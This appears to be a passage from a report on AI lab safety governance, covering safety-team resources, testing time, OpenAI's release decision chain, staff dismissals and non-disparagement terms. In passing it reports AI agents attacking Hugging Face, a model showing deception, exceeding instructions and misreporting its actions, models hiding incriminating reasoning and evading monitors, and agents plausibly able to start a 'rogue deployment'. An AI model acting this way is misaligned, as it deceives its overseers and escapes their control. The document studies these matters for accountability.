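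The 5% figure is arbitrary and sounds much less impressive than 20%, but in the example above it would come to 200 units over four years, compared with 80 or 20 for a fifth of the first year's capacity. The amount grows with the company, and the quarterly count prevents the lab from leaving everything to the last year. Weighting by speed addresses the complaint about old chips. Competitors could not work out from a percentage how many chips the lab owns.

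A quota also has faults. Managers who are short of the target in the last week of a quarter can run pointless experiments or claim safety benefits for a product team's work, and the auditor would have to catch both. A small team may also be unable to use a large share well. Superalignment had about 25 people when it closed, and a fifth of OpenAI's compute might have been more than they could use. The number of refused requests is therefore useful. A team that has 2% and has had no requests refused may have enough, while a team that has 10% and is often refused more probably doesn't. Even this number can mislead if researchers stop asking because they expect a refusal.

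### People and money

Headcounts depend on who counts as safety staff, even though they look simpler than compute. The 25 people in Superalignment did not include others at OpenAI who worked on the safety of existing products. Job titles can also be broad. In its September post, OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. By an equally loose standard, a lab could count content moderators, security engineers and lawyers as safety staff. If Anthropic reported 200 people and Google DeepMind or Meta reported 100, readers would learn little from the comparison without knowing which jobs each company had included.

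The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI and urged the company to build one. xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so this finding rests on public material and could miss safety staff whose work isn't public. Still, a company with a substantial safety team has good reason to mention it, so xAI's silence is some evidence that it doesn't have one.

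AI agents are making headcount a less informative measure of a team's resources. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 working days from agents for every human working day. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and one in ten used more than $7,000. Ten safety researchers using $7,000 a day might run more experiments than thirty using $600. OpenAI gives these figures for the research organisation as a whole, so they do not show how much AI its safety researchers use.

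Spending is also hard to measure because OpenAI values this usage at the prices it charges customers, which may not match its own computing costs. The New Yorker's estimate that the 2023 pledge was potentially worth more than a billion dollars similarly depends on the price of a chip-hour and on how the pledge is read. Without buying anything more, a lab can make its safety spending look larger by reporting it at list prices.

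Safety spending is also hard to judge because some of it serves other purposes. OpenAI wrote in August that securing its research systems had come at "great cost", without naming a sum. Stronger containment of an agent protects the public, but it also protects the company's secrets, and OpenAI would have had to pay for some of it anyway. According to Constantin, OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the new monitoring. That leaves open which internal budget will cover it. If the monitoring uses chips allocated to alignment researchers, the company's safety spending could rise while its safety research shrinks. OpenAI did say that it was moving safety and alignment work to its newly secured systems before other work. This is a modest sign of priority, but it doesn't show how much of the company's resources that work will get.

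### Time to test

Testing time is the only measure on which outsiders have first-hand evidence, because some of them do the testing. In February 2025, METR received an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before its release. Later that year, METR said it had tested OpenAI's o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, a digest of a TechCrunch article, reports that METR expected more effort to bring out better performance. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* adds that METR's tests of o3 were notably shorter than its tests of o1, an earlier flagship. It also cites a Financial Times report that some testers had less than a week. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

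Hurried tests tend to err in the lab's favor. Testers who run out of time usually miss things a model can do, so the model looks less capable than it is and may appear to fall below a threshold in the lab's safety framework. The length of a test also doesn't show how much access the testers had. A tester who has a month but only an early version of the model, or no information about how the lab trained it, may learn less than one who has a week and good access.

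METR has since obtained more information. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI answered a new "assurance checklist" for GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. From February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and some unpublished information, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human knowing.

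This pilot dealt with a gap that METR had pointed out a year earlier. In its post on GPT-4.5, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, METR warned that testing a model before release does not address the risks of using it inside the company. But the pilot doesn't show that testers now get more time before a launch, and a month is not much time for four companies.

More testing time would not solve every problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company allowed limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. This use revealed new kinds of failure that OpenAI's existing pre-release tests had missed. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on these failures. Testers with a longer deadline would probably have missed the same failures if they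 had kept giving the model short tasks.

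## Who listens to the safety team, and can it stop a release?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives decide whether a problem found in testing is bad enough to delay a model's launch. Safety staff supply the evidence and sometimes a recommendation, so a safety team can have a lot of influence over releases and still be unable to stop one. To judge how much the team's objections count, an outsider has to know who receives them and who can overrule them.

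### OpenAI's chain of decisions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how safety findings reach the people who decide on a release. If testers find, for example, that a new model can attack a reasonably well-defended company from start to finish without human help, their results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI. The group judges whether the model has crossed the "High" threshold for cybersecurity. If so, it reads a Safeguards Report on the protections around the model, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, more tests or stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

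The advisory group has less power than its place in this chain suggests. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for a year at a time and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. An adviser who objects too often may not be reappointed. The leadership can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". OpenAI expects the group's recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. This is sensible engineering advice, but it also signals to the advisers that a delayed launch counts against them.

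The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override the group. There is a reasonable case for keeping that power, since a company needs someone who answers for the final decision, and a panel that could block a release just by failing to reach a view would have power without much responsibility. Publishing the overrides might be more useful. OpenAI already says it will record the group's decisions and reasoning, so there should be an internal record of any overruled objection. Employees may also ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for sensitive information. OpenAI promises to tell the public why it releases a model, but it doesn't promise to disclose how often its leaders reject the group's advice.

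In August 2026, OpenAI found that its Astra model might already be at the framework's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had promised that if a model reached that level, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it had expected to update the framework before that happened. It slowed work on Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. eWeek reported that OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run while it prepared a new version of the framework.

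The run restarted on August 28, and six days later OpenAI released Astra as its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does internally, and an alignment evaluation that can block a model before employees use it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that fought OpenAI's change of corporate structure, complains that the company improvised such protections when it needed them. OpenAI did stop the run, to its own disadvantage, but the complaint is fair. The company had no standard written in advance, so it was choosing the conditions for restarting while it judged whether it had met them.

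### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

At Anthropic, a safety official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides with the chief executive whether to release a model. Under the May 2025 version of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, they decide after staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The officer also interprets the policy, receives reports of possible breaches and must tell the board about serious ones. Nobody on OpenAI's advisory group has that much formal power. But in October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, so the person who had to approve new models also helped lead their development.

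If the two decide to release a model, they first send the reports to Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of several companies' policies, also lists escalation to both bodies for high-risk cases. The Trust's members own no shares in Anthropic and can choose a growing number of its directors, up to a majority, but they have no vote on releases. They could eventually replace directors who allow dangerous models to be released, but that would be slow. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without its consent.

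Anthropic has since loosened the rules that these people apply. In February 2026, according to Axios, it withdrew a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections. The argument is plausible, but the change weakens the officer's position, because refusing to sign is easier when the policy spells out when to refuse. In August, days before OpenAI paused some of its work, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down because its safeguards were strong enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

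When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind relies on committees to approve the response plan, "such as" its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Several groups of senior people may see the plan, which is probably good, but the wording doesn't specify which of them must approve it. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which internal body, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives, and asked the company to appoint an executive risk officer.

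Under Meta's February 2025 framework, internal and external researchers would inform a model's risk rating, subject to review by "senior-level decision-makers" whose positions it did not specify. Meta has since published a fuller framework. The institute credited it with more detail on identifying risks but urged Meta to set up a way of auditing its compliance. The institute found no procedure at xAI connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment. If that is right, xAI's published rules would not oblige anyone to act when an evaluator reported that a model had crossed a threshold. xAI may have unpublished internal procedures.

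### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

In an early comparison of three labs' policies, METR found that the labs still only intended to explore oversight by a board or a third party. At OpenAI, such oversight now has legal backing because the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, insisted on it. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit that had controlled the business kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. The table lists the concessions that matter most for safety, with the campaign's account of each.

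| What OpenAI agreed to | Where it stood in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain |
|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns | In the company's charter, but the incidents raise doubts about practice |
| The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and has a contractual right to approve the company's safety actions | The committee exists, but the contract is not public |
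| The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board and may observe the company's board meetings | Zico Kolter holds the post |
| The committee can demand safeguards and halt a release | It has formally requested two delays |
| The company gives the nonprofit staff and resources free of charge | No public evidence of any staff for oversight |
| Within a year, a second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | Nobody yet, with the deadline in late October |
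| The company reports publicly every year on its mission | First report due soon |

The rule about the mission is unusual because an OpenAI director is supposed to leave shareholders' returns out of safety decisions. In an ordinary company, a director who delays a profitable product may have to defend the delay to shareholders. How much the rule protects safety depends on which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions, and Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase.

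The approval right could also be much stronger than the power of reversal in the Preparedness Framework. A committee that must approve a release can block it by withholding approval, while one that can only ask for a reversal has to learn of the problem and act after executives have decided, possibly when customers are already using the model. Outsiders would need to read the contract to know which power the committee has.

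There is good evidence that the committee has some effect. In May 2026 Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. He said that the committee had formally asked for delays twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. The testimony does not establish which models these were or how long the delays lasted. The lack of pushback could mean that the executives respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked for anything very expensive.

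Of the 20 concessions, the campaign rated five as met, eight as presumably met and three as potentially breached. It identified no definite breach. One of the three potential breaches is of the rule about the mission, but the campaign's reasoning there is weak, because the attack on Hugging Face is evidence that people at OpenAI made poor decisions, not that directors put shareholders first.

Its complaint about staffing is more convincing. The committee's part-time directors have no known staff of their own to check what executives tell them. The problem is worse because everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including two directors who joined in July and whose own companies are OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".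 That is an odd description of the body that can halt a release, even though the remark may mean less than it seems to because Taylor was answering a question about research staff.

The campaign also calls OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI describes the newer document as a legal baseline and says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework, where it directs readers for the rules on release decisions. The chain from the advisory group to the board therefore formally remains in place. The campaign still worries that California can penalise OpenAI only for departing from the newer document, which the campaign considers weaker.

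Two of the campaign's five signatories work for Encode, an advocacy group whose president sat on the panel that graded the labs for the Future of Life Institute. When Encode and the institute agree about OpenAI, their judgments are therefore not fully independent.

### Where the safety teams sit

A board committee depends on what staff below it report, and OpenAI has reorganized those staff repeatedly. It closed Superalignment in May 2024. That October it dissolved AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very powerful AI. In February 2026 it disbanded Mission Alignment, a group of six or seven people who explained the company's mission to employees and the public, and described the change as routine. Because Mission Alignment's job was communication, its closure probably had little effect on whether anyone could stop a release, though critics often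 list it with the other two.

The July 2026 reorganisation had more to do with releases. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new title of vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems after the previous head decided to leave. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. The news came out on July 10, a day before the company's agents got into Hugging Face, so the merger cannot explain the warnings OpenAI missed in May and June.

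In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. The Next Web covered the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson then told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Next Web published the denial above its article, conceded that it should have asked for comment first, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

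Both sides describe senior people who each handle one kind of danger, but they disagree over whether this still amounts to a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to narrower work on AI that improves itself. The older arrangement was more centralised. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, a single team gathered the evidence on all the dangers and wrote regular reports for the Safety Advisory Group. As recently as December 2025, OpenAI advertised for one person to lead the technical work on the whole framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

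Splitting the work by subject could cause trouble when dangers combine. A model that is good at hacking is more worrying if it can also work alone for days, because it might break the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to catch everything else. The Preparedness Framework warns of this combination. A cybersecurity lead and a self-improvement lead could each find their part of the risk acceptable, and somebody would still have to judge the combined risk. OpenAI would presumably say that Jain or the advisory group does this.

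### Close to the work, or free to object?

The more favorable reading of these changes, which The Next Web sets out fairly, is that a central safety team is where colleagues file warnings and forget them, while experts who sit with the engineers can get a design changed the same afternoon. The less favorable reading is that staff whose boss is also responsible for research progress will learn which objections are welcome.

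OpenAI's history gives little reason to think that a separate safety team is enough. Superalignment was separate, and executives turned down its requests for chips. Preparedness was still a separate team when the warnings of May and June 2026 went astray. The slowdown in August and the cancelled launch in September both came after the merger with research, but the merger may not explain them. By August OpenAI had suffered a public disaster and Congress was asking questions, so it would probably have become more careful however its teams were organised.

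The loss of the space shuttle Columbia helps distinguish between the two readings because investigators had the emails and meeting records. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle's left wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not try to get them. The shuttle broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

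The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, published that August, found that NASA's safety staff were present in the meetings where decisions were made, but were passive. Their organisation depended on the shuttle programme for money and could not do detailed analysis of its own. Foam had struck shuttles so often that managers had come to regard the strikes as a maintenance problem. Worried engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when normally someone would have had to prove that it was safe.

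The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the engineering requirements and alone could grant waivers from them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the schedule or the budget.

By this standard, safety evaluators can sit next to the people who train the models, as long as someone with no stake in the schedule controls permission to depart from the rules. At OpenAI, the nearest thing to a waiver is the decision to accept remaining risk, which is made by the chief executive, who also answers for launch dates and revenue. Glaese's job combines similar responsibilities one level down. The Safety and Security Committee comes closest to the authority that the Columbia board had in mind, since it is legally free to ignore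 profit, but it has no known staff to do its own analysis.

The comparison has limits. NASA had detailed requirements for a machine it had flown for two decades, so everyone could see when a manager was asking for a waiver. A lab often discovers what a new model can do only after training it, so an authority there may have no written requirements to enforce.

In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious test run continue. The default was to carry on unless somebody could show a reason to stop. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, would reverse this default by putting the burden of proof on developers. OpenAI now believes that they should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full argument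 from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. The proposal will matter most if someone other than the head of the training run decides whether the argument is good enough.

### The model OpenAI held back

On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, until researchers raised concerns during internal tests, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that it showed what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than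 Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and reported what it had done.

OpenAI's decision to give up a flagship launch a few weeks before the date is the best public evidence that the company listens to its safety staff. It made that decision under the merged structure that critics had expected to silence objections. A lab that ignored its evaluators could have released the model with a paragraph of warnings in the system card. The loss was smaller than it first looked, since two other models in the series, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, still came out, according to OpenAI's *Safety* news page. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in mid-November.

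In August The Next Web had proposed judging the reorganised OpenAI by whether it announced its next pause or someone else discovered it. The result was mixed, since The Wall Street Journal broke the story and OpenAI confirmed it later that day, but Jain had talked to the newspaper on the record.

Jain's explanation covered the model's behaviour but not how the decision was made. The safety team may have recommended against release and persuaded reluctant executives, or the executives may have needed no persuading. It is also unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group made a formal recommendation, whether the board's committee took part, and what score would have been good enough. The framework refers only to "sufficiently minimal indications" of behaviour such as deception.

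The executives also had commercial reasons to agree. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, especially from a company whose agents had attacked Hugging Face eleven weeks earlier. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of the safety team's independence than one about a danger that customers would never notice.

OpenAI had faced a case like that on September 3, when it released the original GPT-6 Astra. By OpenAI's account, the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. In tests where staff told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI gave reasons for releasing it anyway. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol, and OpenAI added monitoring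 for whenever customers' copies of the model use tools. These may well be good reasons. If anyone on the safety staff argued for waiting, a record of how the leadership answered them would reveal more about the team's independence than the cancelled launch does.

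## What do resignations, firings and whistleblower rules reveal?

Labs seldom publish arguments between their safety staff and executives, so outsiders usually hear of one only after somebody has left. The account then comes from either a person with a grievance or the company they are criticising. In October 2026, after OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, both kinds of account appeared within days of each other.

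### The dismissals of October 2026

The Wall Street Journal broke the news on October 1. The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the outside review. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken the trust its work requires. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company repeated the accusation on October 9 and added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that it also alleged a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not identify the information,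 who received it or the policy the researchers were accused of breaking in any of these statements.

Researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published their own version the day before in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The table combines that letter with each researcher's posts on X.

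| | The reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no examples and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still working out its rules for an unprecedented investigation |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He was working on an agreement between companies to keep models easy to monitor. Board members and executives knew about it, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
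| Wang | She opened an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She clicked on the message by accident and reported it within minutes |

The letter also deals with rumours. In September The Information, a technology news site, had published an article about a technique behind Astra that could make the model harder to monitor. The three deny leaking it and point out that the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit such techniques. They had also heard that somebody had improperly shared a board-level memo. They write that nobody at OpenAI had raised this with them, so they had no chance to respond.

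Nobody disputes that OpenAI fired the three, that their jobs involved sensitive material, or that Korbak was supposed to talk to METR. Wang agrees that she opened an email she should not have seen. The dispute is over whether the three broke a rule, and whether OpenAI would have fired them for it if they had been less troublesome.

The two sides may be talking about different things when they describe the rule. OpenAI refers to "clear policies", while the researchers mostly refer to norms. They say they followed the working norms of the time and that conduct that was normal in September had become grounds for dismissal in October. A company can have a strict written policy that everyone on a team ignores because the work would otherwise be impossible, and then enforce it against a few people. If that happened, OpenAI's statement would be accurate, and the researchers would still have reason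 to feel singled out. But the accounts do conflict over the Hugging Face investigation, because Korbak could hardly have broken a clear policy before the company had written it.

OpenAI's statements about METR are also hard to reconcile. Forlini reports that the company did not link the firings to its communication with METR. But NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the network the mishandling went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluation group. That wording suggests this work was at least part of the complaint. METR declined to comment.

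These explanations are weak evidence about motive. OpenAI would probably give the same explanation whether the researchers had endangered its secrets or only annoyed an executive. Researchers who had been careless might sincerely call that explanation a pretext. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, sensibly argued that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that the kind of information matters a lot. "Sensitive information" could mean a diagram of an unreleased model or the date of a meeting with METR.

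The letter ends with three recommendations. OpenAI should keep its recent promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access. It should not build frontier models that are harder to monitor while its safety depends on monitoring them. And it should protect open discussion between its researchers and outside safety organisations, with clear rules about how they may work together. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader "strongly" agreed with all three and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." That statement does not commit OpenAI to act. The request for clear rules is the most useful test, because outsiders can check whether OpenAI has published them, and published rules would show whether Korbak's and Balesni's conduct is now allowed.

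Critics emphasized the timing of the firings. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors (2026), noted that two days earlier OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord committing the company to working with an outside evaluator. The piece accuses OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly firing people for doing so. This goes further than the evidence, because the reason Wang reports for the firings had nothing to do with evaluators, and a company can welcome evaluators while insisting on deciding who gives them what information. Koch and the co-authors also help AI whistleblowers for a living, which could bias them but also gives them some knowledge of how such disputes usually go.

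In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that the "leak" was a document on future safety measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing a sensitive detail. He had also sent the board a memo criticising the company's security, but OpenAI denied firing him for it. His account closely resembles Balesni's, which suggests that safety staff and management at OpenAI have disagreed for at least two years about what researchers may show to outsiders.

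CNN (2026) describes a different sort of case from February 2026, in which OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed plans to allow pornographic content in ChatGPT. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague and said the firing was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false". In all these cases, the public has a company's allegation and an employee's denial, but no finding from a neutral party.

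Wang wrote that the message to those still at OpenAI was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. If her former colleagues believe her, they will be more careful about what they tell METR, even if OpenAI had excellent grounds. OpenAI has legitimate reasons to keep personnel files private, including to protect employees' privacy and avoid repeating the disclosure. But the Safety and Security Committee could read the files and report whether the rules had been written down beforehand, without revealing what the researchers had shared.

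### Three resignations

People who resign choose their timing and their words, so their statements reveal more about why they left. Outsiders can check some of these statements more fully than others.

Jan Leike, the co-leader of the Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities (Fortune, 2024). He added that his team had been short of computing power and, as Lawfare quotes him, "sailing against the wind". Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. Although the "shiny products" remark is a matter of opinion, Leike's statement is the most valuable of the three because the shortage of computing power was a factual claim that several colleagues later confirmed to journalists.

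Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left in February 2026. In his resignation letter he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" and that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) treats this as a credibility problem for a company that presents itself as the careful one, but also notes that Sharma named no specific incidents. Without them, his description could fit a lab that regularly gives in to commercial pressure or one that usually resists it. His words still carry some weight because Anthropic's staff tend to sympathize with the company's aims, so he was unlikely to have been hostile from the start.

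David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) says he had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, which are the source of much of what the public knows about the safety of OpenAI's models. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", releasing products and fixing the problems that appear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his objection that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable.

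Robinson called his colleagues smart and hard-working and did not blame them. He complained that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and takes less care than the work needs. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers, improving its monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

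The summer's events support Robinson's description of the method. OpenAI closed one hole, restarted its tests, and learned of the next hole from its victim. His essay is less useful for deciding whether the company had since changed. It appeared five days after OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. That decision showed the sort of caution he was asking for, although one cancelled launch doesn't amount to a change of culture.

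His departure came two days after news of the firings, but Bot Mutiny notes that no connection between the two has been reported. He had probably decided to leave earlier, since people do not usually write and place a long magazine essay in two days.

### What keeps people quiet

Most people who leave a lab's safety team publish no complaints about it. Some have none, while others may have signed a contract that limits what they can say, and outsiders often can't tell which is the case.

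Non-disparagement terms forbid a former employee to criticise the company, even with statements that are true and already public. Confidentiality terms forbid disclosing the company's private information. Labs need confidentiality to protect their designs and their customers' data, but a complaint that leaves out private information tends to be general, like Sharma's, and a more specific one may breach the contract. Equity strengthens both kinds of term. Lab employees receive much of their pay as a stake in the company, and because most frontier labs have not been publicly traded, staff have often needed the company's permission to sell. An employee who may lose that stake, or the chance to sell it, has a strong reason to keep quiet even about things the contract allows them to discuss.

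OpenAI's case involves resignations, firings and whistleblower rules. In May 2024 Vox reported that people leaving the company had to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

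Within days of the report, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's equity. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would, and it released former employees from the non-disparagement terms unless the company had made a matching promise not to criticise them. Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI the power he said he had not known about. He may have signed them without reading the clause, but the company dropped the practice only after journalists exposed it.

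Anthropic put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024, a co-founder said the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns, and Anthropic later wrote this promise into its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the May 2025 version, no such clause may stop a person from raising a safety concern or disclosing that the clause exists.

Releasing people from non-disparagement terms left the confidentiality terms in place. In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter arguing that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signers gave few details about the dangers they had seen. The complaint is reasonable, but the signers couldn't easily give details that they said their contracts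 barred them from sharing. They also wrote that "some of us reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", as quoted in The Verge Today. They wanted companies to let staff raise risk-related concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and not to punish anyone who went public after those channels had failed.

Staff can also feel restrained without a contractual restriction. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish, and that this had a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of very powerful AI. He said he could not speak for everyone who had left, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

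### How much a critic, or a silence, should count

A simple calculation shows what gag terms do to the evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a lab ignores its safety team or heeds it. Suppose also that a researcher who leaves an ignored team criticises the lab in public 60% of the time, and one who leaves a heeded team does so 30% of the time. (These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.)

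If 100 people leave ignored teams and 100 leave heeded ones, 60 of the first group and 30 of the second will criticise the lab. When someone leaves and criticises the lab, the chance that their team was ignored is therefore 60 out of 90, or two in three. Of the 110 who stay silent, 40 come from ignored teams, so silence lowers the probability from 50% to 36%.

Now suppose gag terms cut the share of leavers who speak out to 10% for ignored teams and 5% for heeded ones. If 100 people leave each kind of team, 90 from ignored teams and 95 from heeded ones stay silent, so there is a 49% chance that a silent leaver's team was ignored.

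| | Critics from ignored teams | Critics from heeded teams | Chance the team was ignored, if the leaver criticises | The same chance, if the leaver stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to speak | 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
| Under gag terms | 10% | 5% | 67% | 49% |

Criticism is still as strong evidence as before, because an ignored researcher remains twice as likely to speak out as one who was heeded. Silence, however, is now almost useless as evidence. A lab that wants people to take its former staff's silence as a sign of contentment therefore has good reason to drop its gag terms and prove that it has.

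Gag terms could even make criticism more informative if they deter people with small complaints more than people with large ones. In that case, the rates might fall to 10% and 2%, and a single critic would raise the probability to 83%. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is persuasive because few people would risk most of their wealth over a minor disagreement.

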